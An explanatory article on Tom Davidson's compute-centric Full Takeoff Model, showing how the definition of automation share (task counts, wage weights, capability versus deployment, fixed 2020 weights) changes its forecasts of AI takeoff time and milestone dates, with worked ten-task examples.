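# How the definition of automation share changes the predictions of compute-centric AI takeoff models

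## What do compute-centric takeoff models predict?

Compute-centric takeoff models are economic simulations that forecast the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) from the computing power and algorithm quality of the largest training runs, the long computations that produce AI systems from data. The models convert the size of these computations into a share of human work that AI can do, then calculate how quickly economic output and AI research would grow as that share rises. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from being able to do a sizeable part of human work to being able to do all of it.

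The main example is the Full Takeoff Model (FTM), which Tom Davidson developed at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how many years would pass between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100 percent. He defines a cognitive task as any part of work that the brain does, or that someone could in principle do remotely. This includes nearly all office work and much of a plumber's work, such as inspecting the problem, choosing a plan and deciding what to do from one second to the next. It excludes only physical labour. The automation share is the fraction of cognitive tasks that counts as automated.

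### Effective compute

Researchers measure the computation in a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The largest run as of mid-2022 took about 3e24 of them, a 3 followed by 24 zeros. But the raw count leaves out progress in algorithms, which lets developers get more from each operation as the years go by. Davidson's illustration is that one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. Effective compute folds this in:

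effective compute = dollars spent on the run × FLOP per dollar × algorithm quality

Algorithm quality is 1 for the algorithms of 2020, and 2 once a developer can get the same result with half the FLOP. Multiplying computation by algorithm quality therefore gives the number of FLOP that a developer would have needed in 2020 to train an equally capable system. Epoch AI, the research group that programmed the FTM, says this method is common among researchers.

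The definition makes the strong assumption that better algorithms and more computation are interchangeable, and that some amount of computation, however vast, would have been enough to automate every cognitive task with the algorithms of 2020. The framework cannot represent the possibility that full automation needs a wholly new kind of algorithm.

Because the three factors multiply, their logarithms add, and so do their growth rates. Write E for effective compute, D for dollars, H for FLOP per dollar (hardware) and S for algorithm quality (software). Then ln E = ln D + ln H + ln S, and taking the rate of change of both sides gives

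g(E) = g(D) + g(H) + g(S)

where g is the instantaneous growth rate: a quantity with growth rate g multiplies by e^(gt) over t years. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson works an example with spending growing at 30 percent and the other two factors at 40 percent each. The sum is 110 percent, so effective compute multiplies by e^1.1, or about 3, every year. Ordinary year-on-year percentages would not add up like this. Increases of 30, 40 and 40 percent over a year compound to 1.3 × 1.4 × 1.4 = 2.55, a rise of 155 percent and not 110.

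These quantities are so large that it is easier to count them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), where one OOM is a factor of ten. OOMs add, so ten times the spending and algorithms ten times as good together increase effective compute by 2 OOMs. The growth rate of 110 percent in Davidson's example is 0.48 OOM a year. At that rate, a millionfold increase, or 6 OOMs, takes between 12 and 13 years.

### How the Full Takeoff Model works

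The FTM joins two older lines of work. One began with Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), usually shortened to "Bio Anchors". Bio Anchors used comparisons with biological systems, such as the human brain, to estimate how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI" (AI that speeds up economic growth about tenfold) with 2020 algorithms. Cotra then projected when a training run of that size would become affordable. The method yields a date for one event, and it assumes that hardware and algorithms improve at steady rates until then, with no speedup from AI.

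Economists already had models of what happens when machines take over some tasks but not others. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones treat AI as the latest form of automation, a process that has run for at least 200 years, and examine what happens when it extends to producing new ideas as well as goods. Davidson combined this kind of model with Cotra's. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he lists two major changes to Cotra's design: progress in hardware and software now depends on research spending, and AI systems short of full capability now do some of the work.

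The simulation advances in small time steps. At each step, it multiplies the three factors to get the effective compute of the largest training run. An assumed relation, the automation curve, converts that number into an automation share. The share then enters three production functions from *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each function calculates output from human labour, physical capital and the effective compute available for running AI.

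A rising automation share increases output because people move to the tasks that AI cannot yet do. In a simplified model without capital, suppose AI takes over half of all tasks and does each at least as well as people did. The same workforce can then put twice as much labour into each remaining task, so total output at least doubles. Likewise, automating half of the tasks in software research initially at least doubles the amount of research done per year.

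More output provides more money for chips and training runs. Additional research makes computation cheaper and improves algorithms, though with diminishing returns. From historical data, Davidson estimated that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research brings about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, while each doubling for software research brings only about 1.25 doublings of algorithm quality. As all three factors of effective compute rise, the next time step begins with a larger training run, and the automation share rises again. In the model, investors and governments "wake up" to AI's potential once it could automate about 6 percent of tasks, and they then begin to raise their spending much faster, which speeds up the loop.

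### The effective FLOP gap

In Davidson's best-guess scenario, AI can perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks at 1e32 effective FLOP and all of them at 1e36. Davidson calls this 10,000-fold difference, or 4 OOMs, the effective FLOP gap. He borrows the roboticist Hans Moravec's picture of human abilities as a landscape and AI as a rising tide. The gap is how much further the water has to rise to go from covering a fifth of the land to covering all of it.

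The upper figure comes from Cotra's work. Her median for transformative AI was 1e35, and Davidson added one OOM on the ground that doing every cognitive task is harder than transforming the economy. The lower figure depends on the size of the gap, for which the evidence is thin and points in several directions:

- The training run of the language model GPT-3 was about 300 times as large as that of GPT-2. Davidson guessed, after trying both, that two more jumps of that size might carry AI from 20 percent of tasks to all of them, which makes about 5 OOMs.
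- Among humans, a brain 10 percent larger goes with roughly 5 extra IQ points. Stretched to a brain ten times as large (Davidson's own word for the extrapolation is "heroically"), this gives about 120 points, surely enough to cross the gap. A model ten times as large might need 100 times the training computation, hence about 2 OOMs.
- Jobs are hard to automate in part. If AI that can slot into a workflow and take over a fifth of it must already be nearly good enough to take over the rest, the gap is smaller than the other evidence suggests.

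Davidson points out that the comparison with brains has a weakness, because it puts ability on a single scale. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies better than any human but can't do most other tasks. AI with similarly uneven abilities could automate many tasks long before it could automate all of them, which would widen the gap. Davidson settled on a gap of 4 orders of magnitude and thought anything from about 1 to about 8 plausible.

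If the requirement for full automation stays at 1e36, a wider gap between the 20 percent mark and full automation makes takeoff longer, since effective compute has to grow more between the two, but it also brings full automation sooner. This is because the 20 percent mark sits at a lower level of effective compute, so AI starts to help with research earlier.

### The estimates of 2023

The simplest estimate of takeoff time divides the size of the effective compute gap by the rate at which effective compute grows. Davidson expected average growth of about 0.5 OOM a year while AI crossed the gap, so a gap of 4 OOMs would take 8 years. Growth is faster at first, at about 0.7 OOM a year, because developers can devote a growing fraction of the world's AI chips to a single training run. When that fraction can rise no further, growth drops to about 0.4 OOM a year. Davidson estimated that the rising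 fraction would supply one OOM, leaving 3 OOMs to come from other sources at 0.4 a year, for a total takeoff time of 7.5 years.

The same arithmetic shows that the time required depends heavily on the size of the gap. If the gap were 2 OOMs instead of 4, the fraction of chips would again supply one OOM and the other would take two and a half years, so halving the gap would cut the time by two thirds. At Cotra's slower growth rates, a gap of 4 OOMs would take between 11 and 15 years to close.

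The 8-year takeoff estimate doesn't include any help from AI. When Davidson ran the full simulation with human investment alone, additional bottlenecks lengthened takeoff to about 12 years. Letting AI take over tasks in research and the wider economy shortened it to about 5 years, his best-guess result.

He and his collaborators also ran a Monte Carlo analysis of 10,000 simulations, each with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs. The median takeoff time was about 3 years, which is shorter than the best guess for two reasons. First, they discarded draws implying that AI could already automate more than 1 percent of the economy, which lowered the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3. Second, many of the remaining draws made research tasks easier to automate than other work, so by the time AI could do 20 percent of tasks in the economy, it was already doing a larger share of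 AI research.

These results are from 2023, and the inputs have since grown faster than Davidson assumed. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to multiply by 3.6 a year, but it has multiplied by 10.7. Most of the error came from algorithms, which improved by about 200 percent a year rather than the expected 30 percent. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that physical training compute, which excludes algorithmic improvements, has grown by 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year since 2020.

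At a growth rate of 10.7 times a year, 4 OOMs would take a little under 4 years without any help from AI. That estimate is probably too hasty, because part of the recent growth comes from spending that cannot keep multiplying at this rate, and takeoff time depends on the speed after the 20 percent mark, not before it. Updating the inputs has a clearer effect on dates. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which presents a later model by another group of forecasters, reports that the FTM with updated inputs predicts full automation in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

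### Three outputs and three choices of definition

Takeoff time is the FTM's main output, but changing the definition of automation share can shift its other outputs by different amounts. The 20 percent date is the year the automation share first reaches 20 percent. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, AI can automate all cognitive tasks in 2044 after a 5-year takeoff, so the 20 percent date is around 2039. The Monte Carlo median for full automation was 2043. A run described on the model's website gave 2045, with a median takeoff of 3.6 years.

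The growth year is the first year in which economic output grows faster than a stated rate. Davidson mentions 30 percent a year in his summary and uses 20 percent in the full report; world output has recently grown about 3 percent a year. In the Monte Carlo results, the median doubling time of world output is 8.4 years (about 9 percent annual growth) five years before full automation, and 2.4 years (about 33 percent) two years before. Growth therefore passes 30 percent roughly two years before full automation. Davidson thinks these growth rates are too high because the model assumes no delay between developing an AI system and putting it to work.

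Davidson calls his choice of 20 percent as the starting point "fairly arbitrary". He rejected 5 percent because one or two isolated successes, such as automated driving, could be enough to reach it, and 50 percent because AI might already be transforming the economy by then. He also estimated that AI able to do 20 percent of the work could add roughly $10 trillion a year, since world output was about $100 trillion a year and about half of that went to pay for human labour.

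The meaning of an automation share such as 20 percent depends on how one counts tasks. One can count every task equally or give each a wage weight equal to its share of total pay, as Davidson does with 2020 pay. A binary rule counts a task only when AI can do all of it, while a fractional rule counts it in proportion to the part that AI can do. The capability criterion counts a task once AI could do it, and the deployment criterion counts it only once AI is doing it. Davidson adopts the capability criterion in a form that allows up to a year for adjustments.

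## Where does the definition enter the model?

The FTM uses the automation share in five places:

- The automation curve converts effective compute into a share at each time step.
- A share of 6 percent triggers the "wake-up" of investors and governments.
- A filter removes simulations that start with an implausibly high share.
- The production functions turn the share into economic output and research progress.
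- The reported milestones are the dates on which the share reaches 20 and 100 percent.

A new definition changes the simulated futures and can move every date in the results, unless it applies only to the milestones, in which case it changes only how someone reads a finished simulation.

### How one number shapes the automation curve

Davidson estimates that automating 20 percent of tasks requires 1e32 effective FLOP and that automating all of them requires 1e36. The simulation also needs the points between and below these two, for which he had very little evidence. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, he calls his way of filling them in "pretty hacky". Given the requirement for full automation, the rest of the curve depends only on the effective FLOP gap, which is the distance from 20 to 100 percent. The distance from about 1 percent to 20 percent is half that gap, and each additional order of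 magnitude unlocks more tasks than the one before.

The FTM's code does this by dividing the gap into seven equal steps, measured in OOMs. Six automation shares then sit at fixed numbers of steps below the requirement for full automation:

| Automation share | Steps below full automation | Effective FLOP in the best-guess scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 10^36 |
| 50% | 4 | 10^33.7 |
| 20% | 7 | 10^32 |
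| 10% | 8.5 | 10^31.1 |
| 5% | 9.5 | 10^30.6 |
| 0% | 10.5 | 10^30 |

Straight lines join these points when effective compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale. In the best-guess scenario, where one step is 4/7 of an OOM, the share rises by about 9 percentage points between 1e30 and 1e31, then by about 11, 18, 19, 22 and 22 points over the next five OOMs.

The slope rises because Davidson thought recent OOMs had unlocked very few tasks and expected the pace to pick up gradually. He made the lower part of the curve so narrow for a more practical reason: his best guess, that the stretch from 1 to 20 percent is at least about as wide as the stretch from 20 to 100 percent, would have ruled out too many scenarios. Suppose that full automation needs 1e30 effective FLOP and the stretch from 20 to 100 percent is 4 OOMs. If the lower stretch were equally wide, AI could do 1 percent of tasks at about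 1e22 FLOP, and developers had already carried out training runs of 3e24. AI should then have been able to add well over $500 billion a year to the world economy, far more than its revenue at the time.

Davidson suspected that the shape of the curve matters less than the size of the gap. This is plausible for takeoff time, since the gap determines both the 20 percent point and its distance from full automation. But the wake-up threshold and the filter depend on the part of the curve below 20 percent, which is where the FTM departs from his best guess. If that part were as wide as the part above 20 percent, AI would reach 6 percent with about a twentieth of the effective compute.

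Automating a task requires both a large enough training run and enough computing power to run the resulting AI in place of everyone who does the task. If people write a billion emails a day, for example, AI must be able to write more than a billion equally good ones. Davidson therefore separates tasks that AI can "perform" from tasks that it can "automate", and his main milestones count only the latter. The distinction seldom matters in the FTM, because by the time developers can train an AI for a task, there are usually plenty of chips to run it on.

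The model also has more than one automation share. Hardware and software research have their own curve, with slightly lower requirements than the wider economy. They also have their own weights, which are larger for tasks where doing more of the task would raise research output more.

### The wake-up threshold and the filter

Before wake-up, inputs to hardware research grow at about 4 percent a year and inputs to software research at about 20 percent. Afterwards, these rates rise to 17 and 25 percent, and the fraction of the world's AI chips in the largest training run roughly triples each year until it reaches a ceiling. The date of wake-up therefore affects everything later in the model, including the date of full automation.

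The 6 percent threshold is a guess, but Davidson weights tasks by pay, so 6 percent of tasks corresponds to about $3 trillion of the world's yearly wages, which gives investors a clear reason to care. Six percent of an unweighted list of tasks could be worth much more or much less, so investors would have no particular reason to react at that point.

The 6 percent point on the automation curve is 9.3 steps below full automation, or 1.33 times the gap. In the best-guess scenario, wake-up therefore happens at about 5e30 effective FLOP, 1.3 OOMs below the 20 percent mark.

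The Monte Carlo analysis filtered out draws in which AI could already automate more than 1 percent of the economy or more than 5 percent of hardware and software research. Davidson and his collaborators then redrew every input except the requirement for full automation, because Cotra had already adjusted her estimates to reflect how far existing AI seemed to be from transforming the economy. Much of the correction therefore came from narrowing the gap. According to Davidson, the narrower median gap (3.3 OOMs instead of 4) reduced the median takeoff time to about 4 years, compared with 5 in the best-guess scenario.

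The curve can be used to estimate which gaps pass the filter. The 1 percent point lies 1.47 times the gap below full automation. If full automation needs 1e30 effective FLOP and the largest run so far is 3e24, they are 5.5 OOMs apart, so the widest gap that passes is 5.5 / 1.47, or about 3.7 OOMs. If full automation needs 1e36, gaps of up to about 7.8 OOMs pass. The filter therefore mainly removes wide gaps from simulations in which full automation needs comparatively little compute.

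The 1 percent limit reflects a judgement about AI in the early 2020s that depends on the definition. Someone who gave credit for half-automated tasks might have concluded that AI could already do 5 percent of the economy's work. With a 5 percent limit, the widest permitted gap in the 1e30 case would be 4.1 OOMs instead of 3.7. The change is fairly small because the curve climbs from 1 to 5 percent in less than half an OOM. Davidson's decision to make the lower stretch narrow has a larger effect. With equally wide stretches and the original 1 percent limit, the widest permitted gap would be only 2.8 OOMs.

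### Production functions and milestones

The three production functions in the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* leave the least room to choose a definition. Each task in them starts with an equal share of total output, so a given fraction of tasks is also the same fraction of economic value. Entering a plain count of real-world tasks would therefore change what the equations mean.

The milestones include the 20 percent date and takeoff time, both for the whole economy and for AI research. The *Takeoff speeds report* also has milestones that do not depend on how one defines 20 percent:

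- the time it takes for annual economic growth to rise from 5 to 20 percent
- the year in which the world can run 10 billion AIs that can each do every cognitive task
- the time in which the cognitive output of people and AI together rises from 2 times to 10 times what it would have been without AI

Davidson says his capability measures are in one respect less meaningful than economic growth, since they are much harder to observe and some might be artefacts of the model. He is still more confident in his capability forecasts, because forecasting growth requires further assumptions about regulation, physical equipment and the work of fitting AI into businesses.

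### A ten-task example

A toy economy with ten tasks makes the definitions easier to compare. In year 0, the largest training run uses 10^30 effective FLOP, growing by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. A task becomes automatable once effective compute reaches the level the task requires.

| Task | Effective FLOP required | Year | Share with equal weights | Share with alternative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
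| 1 | 10^30 | 0 | 10% | 6% |
| 2 | 10^31 | 2 | 20% | 12% |
| 3 | 10^32 | 4 | 30% | 24% |
| 4 | 10^32.5 | 5 | 40% | 36% |
| 5 | 10^33 | 6 | 50% | 48% |
| 6 | 10^33.5 | 7 | 60% | 60% |
| 7 | 10^34 | 8 | 70% | 72% |
| 8 | 10^34.5 | 9 | 80% | 84% |
| 9 | 10^35 | 10 | 90% | 96% |
| 10 | 10^36 | 12 | 100% | 100% |

With equal weights, the automation share reaches 20 percent in year 2 and 100 percent in year 12, so takeoff time is 10 years. The effective FLOP gap runs from 10^31 to 10^36, and crossing those 5 orders of magnitude at 0.5 a year also takes 10 years.

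The alternative weights in the last column are arbitrary. They are 6 percent for each of the two easiest tasks, 4 percent for the hardest task and 12 percent for each of the other seven.

The example leaves out feedback from automation to research. Its effective compute grows at the same rate however many tasks AI can do. In the FTM, that growth would speed up as AI automated more tasks, so the later tasks would be automated closer together in time.

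### Relabelling

Relabelling means changing the definition used to read a model's output without changing the simulated history. In the ten-task example, switching to the alternative weights moves the date of 20 percent automation from year 2 to year 4. Full automation stays in year 12, so takeoff time falls from 10 years to 8.

The same thing happens with any set of positive weights. Let t_i be the date on which AI becomes able to do task i, and let w_i be the weight of that task, with all the weights adding up to 1. The automation share at time t is then

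S(t) = the sum of w_i over all tasks with t_i ≤ t

S(t) equals 1 only when the sum includes every task, which happens on the latest of the dates t_i, whatever the weights are. Takeoff time is the difference between this fixed date and the 20 percent date, so moving the 20 percent date later by some number of years shortens takeoff by the same number.

In Davidson's best-guess scenario, the automation share reaches 20 percent around 2039 and 100 percent in 2044. If another set of weights put the 20 percent date in 2041, takeoff would last 3 years instead of 5. That would sound more abrupt, even though AI could do the same things in each year.

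The weights have to be positive because a task with zero weight drops out of the sum. If the hardest task in the example had zero weight, the share would reach 100 percent in year 10.

The argument also fails for an endpoint below 100 percent. Suppose that takeoff ends at 95 percent. With equal weights, the share is 90 percent in year 10 and doesn't pass 95 percent until year 12, so takeoff still takes 10 years. With the alternative weights, the share is already 96 percent in year 10, so takeoff runs from year 4 to year 10 and takes 6 years. Takeoff is four years shorter, although the 20 percent date moves by only two years.

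How tasks are weighted matters for comparing forecasts, since people often speak of AI that can do "nearly all" tasks, and the *Takeoff speeds report* uses "virtually all" in one of its definitions. On the FTM's best-guess curve, 95 percent automation needs 10^35.8 effective FLOP, so close to the requirement for 100 percent that the difference hardly matters. But tasks that need more than 10^35 make up 22 percent of the total on that curve. If they were weighted at less than 5 percent, AI would pass 95 percent automation before 10^35.

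A definition can also move the endpoint by changing the dates t_i, as the deployment criterion does. Suppose businesses take two years to start using AI for each of the two easiest tasks and longer for the others, up to five years for the hardest. The 20 percent date then moves from year 2 to year 4, as it did with the alternative weights. But the hardest task now counts as automated only in year 17, so takeoff time rises to 13 years, whereas the alternative weights reduced it to 8.

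### Recalibrating

Recalibrating means changing the definition behind a model's inputs, which also changes the simulated history. The ten-task example can show the difference if we temporarily add a simple form of wake-up, in which effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year, instead of 0.5, once the automation share reaches 20 percent.

With equal weights, the share reaches 20 percent in year 2, at 10^31 effective FLOP. The remaining 5 OOMs take 5 years, so full automation arrives in year 7. With the alternative weights, the share doesn't reach 20 percent until year 4, at 10^32. The remaining 4 OOMs take 4 years, so full automation arrives in year 8. This time the change of weights also delays full automation, because investors in the toy economy respond later.

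Converting the threshold would avoid this. The share reaches 20 percent with equal weights at the same moment it reaches 12 percent with the alternative weights, so setting wake-up at 12 percent under the alternative weights would leave the simulation unchanged. The simulated history changes only if someone keeps a number such as 20 percent, or the FTM's 6 percent, but changes the definition of the share it refers to.

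This can happen unintentionally, because the evidence for an input may use a different definition from the model. One source for Davidson's estimate of the effective FLOP gap was Lukas Finnveden's extrapolation of how successors to GPT-3 would score on various benchmarks (standardised tests of AI). It suggested that AI would pass 90 percent on the first benchmark about 4 or 5 OOMs before the last. That gap is between the easiest and the hardest benchmark, and neither is weighted by pay. Davidson lowered the figure to about 3 OOMs to allow for more efficient training, then tentatively added 2 because paid work is more varied than language tests. The addition is reasonable, but it also converts one definition into another, and he had to rely on judgement to make it.

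Recalibrating affects the model's predictions most when it changes the gap between the effective FLOP needed for 20 percent automation and for full automation. Someone who counts tasks equally might conclude that AI could do 20 percent of them at 1e30 effective FLOP instead of 1e32. If they enter this figure in the FTM and leave full automation at 1e36, the gap widens from 4 OOMs to 6, and the code stretches the whole curve to fit. The automation share at 1e32 effective FLOP then rises from 20 percent to 43 percent. The 6 percent point falls from about 5e30 to 1e28, so wake-up requires about 450 times less effective compute.

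Full automation then arrives sooner, as it does whenever the gap below a fixed requirement widens, because AI starts to help with research earlier and investors raise their spending earlier. The timing of this help can shift the date of full automation by several years. Davidson compared his dates for full automation with Cotra's dates for transformative AI, and estimated that help from less capable AI systems made his about 6 years earlier.

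That comparison keeps the other inputs fixed, which may not be realistic. Whatever makes the last tasks hard to automate, such as a shortage of suitable training data, might also make AI less useful in research before it can do every task. The wider gap would then come with slower progress toward full automation, which might not arrive sooner after all.

Because the curve is built from one number, evidence that the last tasks to be automated need more compute also lowers the model's requirement for the first tasks, even if the evidence has nothing to do with them. Suppose new evidence shows that the hardest tasks need 1e39 effective FLOP instead of 1e36, while the requirement for 20 percent stays at 1e32. The gap between the two requirements grows from 4 OOMs to 7. The lower part of the curve is always half as wide as this gap, so it stretches too, and the 6 percent point falls from 10^30.7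 to 10^29.7. With the other best-guess inputs unchanged, wake-up comes about 2.4 years earlier in the FTM.

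## What changes when tasks are weighted by wages instead of counted?

The alternative weights in the ten-task example were arbitrary, but Davidson takes his from 2020 pay. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, he adds up what everyone who does a task earns from it:

weight of a task = (hours × hourly pay, added up over everyone who does the task) / (total pay)

Suppose a lawyer earns $100 an hour and a clerk earns $20, and each spends ten hours a week drafting contracts. Together they add $1,200 a week to the task's weight, $1,000 of it from the lawyer. A low-paid task can still have a large weight if enough people spend time on it.

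The formula doesn't specify how to treat jobs in which people think and move at the same time. A plumber's hourly rate pays for both, and hours worked can't be used to divide it between them. Davidson attributes most of it to thinking, because plumbers are set apart by knowing what to do rather than by being able to make the movements. He assumes that cognitive labour receives half of world output, which is about as much as all labour receives, and he concedes that his figure is too high.

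### Pay and contribution to output

Davidson's more precise definition weights tasks by their effect on economic output and doesn't mention pay. A task's weight is the percentage by which output would rise if people did 1 percent more of the task, which economists call an elasticity. If 1 percent more nursing would raise output by 0.02 percent, nursing has a weight of 0.02. His models assume that doing 1 percent more of every task at once, including those that machines do, would raise output by 1 percent, so the elasticities of all tasks add up to 1.

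According to Davidson, the two definitions should agree if the economy allocates its resources efficiently. In particular, an hour of work must earn what it adds to output. Let X be the hours that people spend on a task, p the hourly pay and Y total output. Doing 1 percent more of the task takes 0.01 × X extra hours. Each extra hour adds p to output, so output rises by 0.01 × X × p, which is (X × p) / Y percent of the total. Since X × p is the total pay for the task, the task's elasticity equals its pay as a share of output. For tasks that machines do, the rent on the equipment takes the place of pay.

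Under Davidson's assumption about cognitive labour, the elasticities of all cognitive tasks add up to 0.5. Dividing each by 0.5 gives the wage weights, which add up to 1.

Pay often doesn't match what work adds to output. An employer with no local competitors can pay people less than they add. A researcher's discoveries may benefit other companies more than the one that pays the salary. Volunteers who maintain free software earn nothing for it, so their work has a wage weight of zero and drops out of the automation share, although many businesses would struggle without the software. In such cases the FTM's equations require the elasticity, but pay is much easier to measure.

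### Equal tasks in the model, unequal tasks in the world

Counting tasks and weighting them by pay are equivalent in the FTM, because all tasks start with equal shares of output and can be treated as equal shares of total pay.

The two measures differ when someone matches a list of real tasks to these slices. *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude, is based on O*NET, a database of the tasks in about 800 US occupations. One entry is authorising drug refills and giving pharmacies information about prescriptions. Another is reading source documents and entering the data. There is no reason to expect total pay for the two to be equal. An entry that accounts for 3 percent of all pay would fill three slices out of 100, while hundreds of minor entries might share one.

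A plain count also depends on how finely the list divides the work. Suppose a list has ten tasks and AI can do two of them, or 20 percent. If someone splits one of the other eight into five smaller tasks, the list has 14 entries and the share falls to 14 percent, although neither AI nor the economy has changed. Wage weights avoid this problem because the wages for the five parts add up to the wages for the original task. This is a good reason to prefer wage weights even if one doubts that pay reflects what work contributes.

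### Does AI take over well-paid work first?

In the ten-task example, the effect of wage weights depends on which tasks pay well. The weights could rise from 4 percent of total pay for the task that is easiest for AI to 20 percent for the hardest, or the same weights could run in the opposite order.

| Task | Year AI can do it | Weight, low-paid tasks first | Share so far | Weight, high-paid tasks first | Share so far |
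|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4% | 4% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 2 | 4% | 8% | 16% | 36% |
| 3 | 4 | 5% | 13% | 14% | 50% |
| 4 | 5 | 7% | 20% | 12% | 62% |
| 5 | 6 | 8% | 28% | 10% | 72% |
| 6 | 7 | 10% | 38% | 8% | 80% |
| 7 | 8 | 12% | 50% | 7% | 87% |
| 8 | 9 | 14% | 64% | 5% | 92% |
| 9 | 10 | 16% | 80% | 4% | 96% |
| 10 | 12 | 20% | 100% | 4% | 100% |

When tasks are counted equally, the automation share reaches 20 percent in year 2 and takeoff takes 10 years. When tasks are weighted by wages, the result depends on which are automated first. If low-paid tasks are automated first, the share reaches 20 percent in year 5 and takeoff takes 7 years. If high-paid tasks are automated first, the share is already 20 percent in year 0 and takeoff takes 12 years. Full automation comes in year 12 in every case, because with any positive weights the share reaches 100 percent only when the last task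 is automated.

The date of 50 percent automation moves almost as much, from year 4 if high-paid tasks are automated first to year 8 if low-paid tasks are. The 6 percent mark, at which investors in the FTM start raising their AI spending faster, comes in year 0 and year 2 respectively.

The relation between the two kinds of share is simple:

share by pay = share by count × (average pay for the tasks AI can do / average pay for all tasks)

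When low-paid tasks are automated first, AI can do four of the ten tasks in year 5, or 40 percent by count. Those four tasks average 5 percent of all pay each, compared with an average of 10 percent across all ten, so the share by pay is half as large, or 20 percent. The same formula works with hours of work in place of the count and hourly pay in place of pay per task. That version is more useful in practice because most of the evidence covers hourly or annual pay, not the total earned from each task.

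The evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly suggests that AI is more useful in better-paid work. Built In's *AI Probably Won’t Take Your Job — But Someone Using it Might* reports an Anthropic analysis of what US workers earn for the kinds of tasks that people bring to Claude. In February 2026 the average was $47.90 an hour, 28 percent more than the $37.30 average for all work. The gap was 32 percent in January 2025.

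Pay also differed widely between occupations in Anthropic's labour-market study, where workers in the most exposed quarter earned 47 percent more on average than the 30 percent of workers with no exposure. The study counts a task as exposed if a language model could in theory make it at least twice as fast and people already use Claude for it at work. Tasks that people do with Claude get half the weight of tasks they hand over completely.

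The workers with no exposure include cooks, dishwashers and motorcycle mechanics, so the comparison is largely between office work and manual work. How much this matters for the automation share depends on the plumber problem. Davidson counts most of a cook's pay as pay for seeing, judging and deciding, which are cognitive tasks that current AI seldom takes over. On his accounting, a good deal of low-paid cognitive work will probably be automated late. Someone who treats cooking mainly as physical labour would leave it out and compare office jobs with each other, where the pattern is much less clear. Anthropic's most exposed occupations include well-paid computer programmers but also customer service representatives and data entry keyers.

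A more serious difficulty is that AI can help someone with a task without automating it. *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert Drowns, 2025) found a small positive correlation between exposure to AI and income. But uses that assist a worker were associated with higher wages, and uses that replace the worker's effort with lower wages. The automation share in the FTM counts only tasks that AI can take over, so the uses that replace effort are the better guide, and they suggest that low-paid tasks will be automated first.

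The 28 percent figure allows a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose the tasks AI can do pay 28 percent more per hour than the average task. When AI can do 20 percent of cognitive work by hours, it can do about 26 percent by pay. On the FTM's best-guess curve, these two shares are a third of an order of magnitude of effective compute apart. Davidson expects effective compute to grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at that stage, so the share by pay would reach 20 percent about half a year before the share by hours, making takeoff half a year longer.

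This is much less than the five-year spread in the ten-task example, where the best-paid task accounts for five times as much pay as the worst-paid one. Counting the tasks on a real list could still give a very different date from weighting them by pay, because tasks differ in hours worked as well as in hourly wage.

### Why the weights stay fixed at 2020

The share of pay that goes to each task changes over time. As machines made food abundant, the share of income that people earn by producing it fell, while the share for health care and education has grown because they are much harder to automate. Because of this pattern, known as Baumol's cost disease, wage weights are only meaningful with a date.

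The date used to set the weights can make a large difference. Machines have already automated more than 70 percent of the tasks that people did in 1700, according to an objection that Davidson discusses in an appendix. With 1700 weights, the automation share passed 20 percent long ago, and economic growth never exploded. Davidson replies that the speed of automation matters more than the total. In his models, automating 90 percent of tasks makes output per person at least ten times as large. Over 300 years that might mean growth of about 1 percent a year, but over ten years it would mean more than 20 percent a year. He adds that past automation was never complete, and that many growth models predict a different outcome when automation is complete.

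In the FTM, the size of this shift depends on rho, a substitution parameter that describes how well doing more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. When rho is 0, a task keeps the same share of income however much of the task gets done. When rho is negative, tasks that become abundant lose income share to tasks that remain scarce. Davidson's best guess for rho is -0.5.

Suppose that AI has automated half of all tasks and does 100 times as much of each as people do of each remaining task. Every task started with an equal share, so a task's share of income is now proportional to the amount done, raised to the power of rho. For an automated task this is 100^(-0.5) = 0.1, and for a remaining task it is 1. The automated half therefore earns

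0.1 / (0.1 + 1) = 0.09

or about 9 percent of income. If AI did only 10 times as much of each task, the figure would be 24 percent, and if it did 1,000 times as much, 3 percent.

The fall in share doesn't mean that the automated work has become less useful. If everyone moves to the remaining tasks, total output in this simple economy without machines rises to 6.6 times its previous level. The automated half then earns about 20 percent more than people used to earn from it, even though its share has fallen from 50 to 9 percent.

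Someone who used current weights would report 9 percent automation where Davidson's fixed weights give 50 percent. Worse, the share could fall as AI improved. If AI went from doing 10 times as much of each automated task to doing 100 times as much, without automating any new tasks, the share would drop from 24 to 9 percent.

Current weights would also make takeoff look much more sudden. With AI doing 100 times as much of each automated task, the automation share by current weights reaches 20 percent only when the share by fixed weights is 71 percent. On the best-guess curve, that takes 10^34.7 effective FLOP, which leaves 1.3 OOMs until full automation instead of 4. The difference is only in labelling, but it is the best argument for fixing the weights, because a takeoff that starts at 71 percent would leave out most of the period Davidson wanted to measure.

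In their study of past and future automation, Jones and Tonetti also treat tasks as complements, so hard-to-automate work limits total output however cheap the rest becomes. If tasks were easy to substitute for each other (rho above 0), abundant work would earn a larger share of income, and current weights would give a higher automation share than fixed weights.

Fixed weights do not remove the effect of automation before 2020. The FTM assumes that computers already do a small share of software research tasks at the start, such as the arithmetic in calculators and spreadsheets. Davidson makes this share small because these tools cost very little compared with a developer's salary. Weighting the same arithmetic by what people would have been paid to do it before computers might give it a much larger share.

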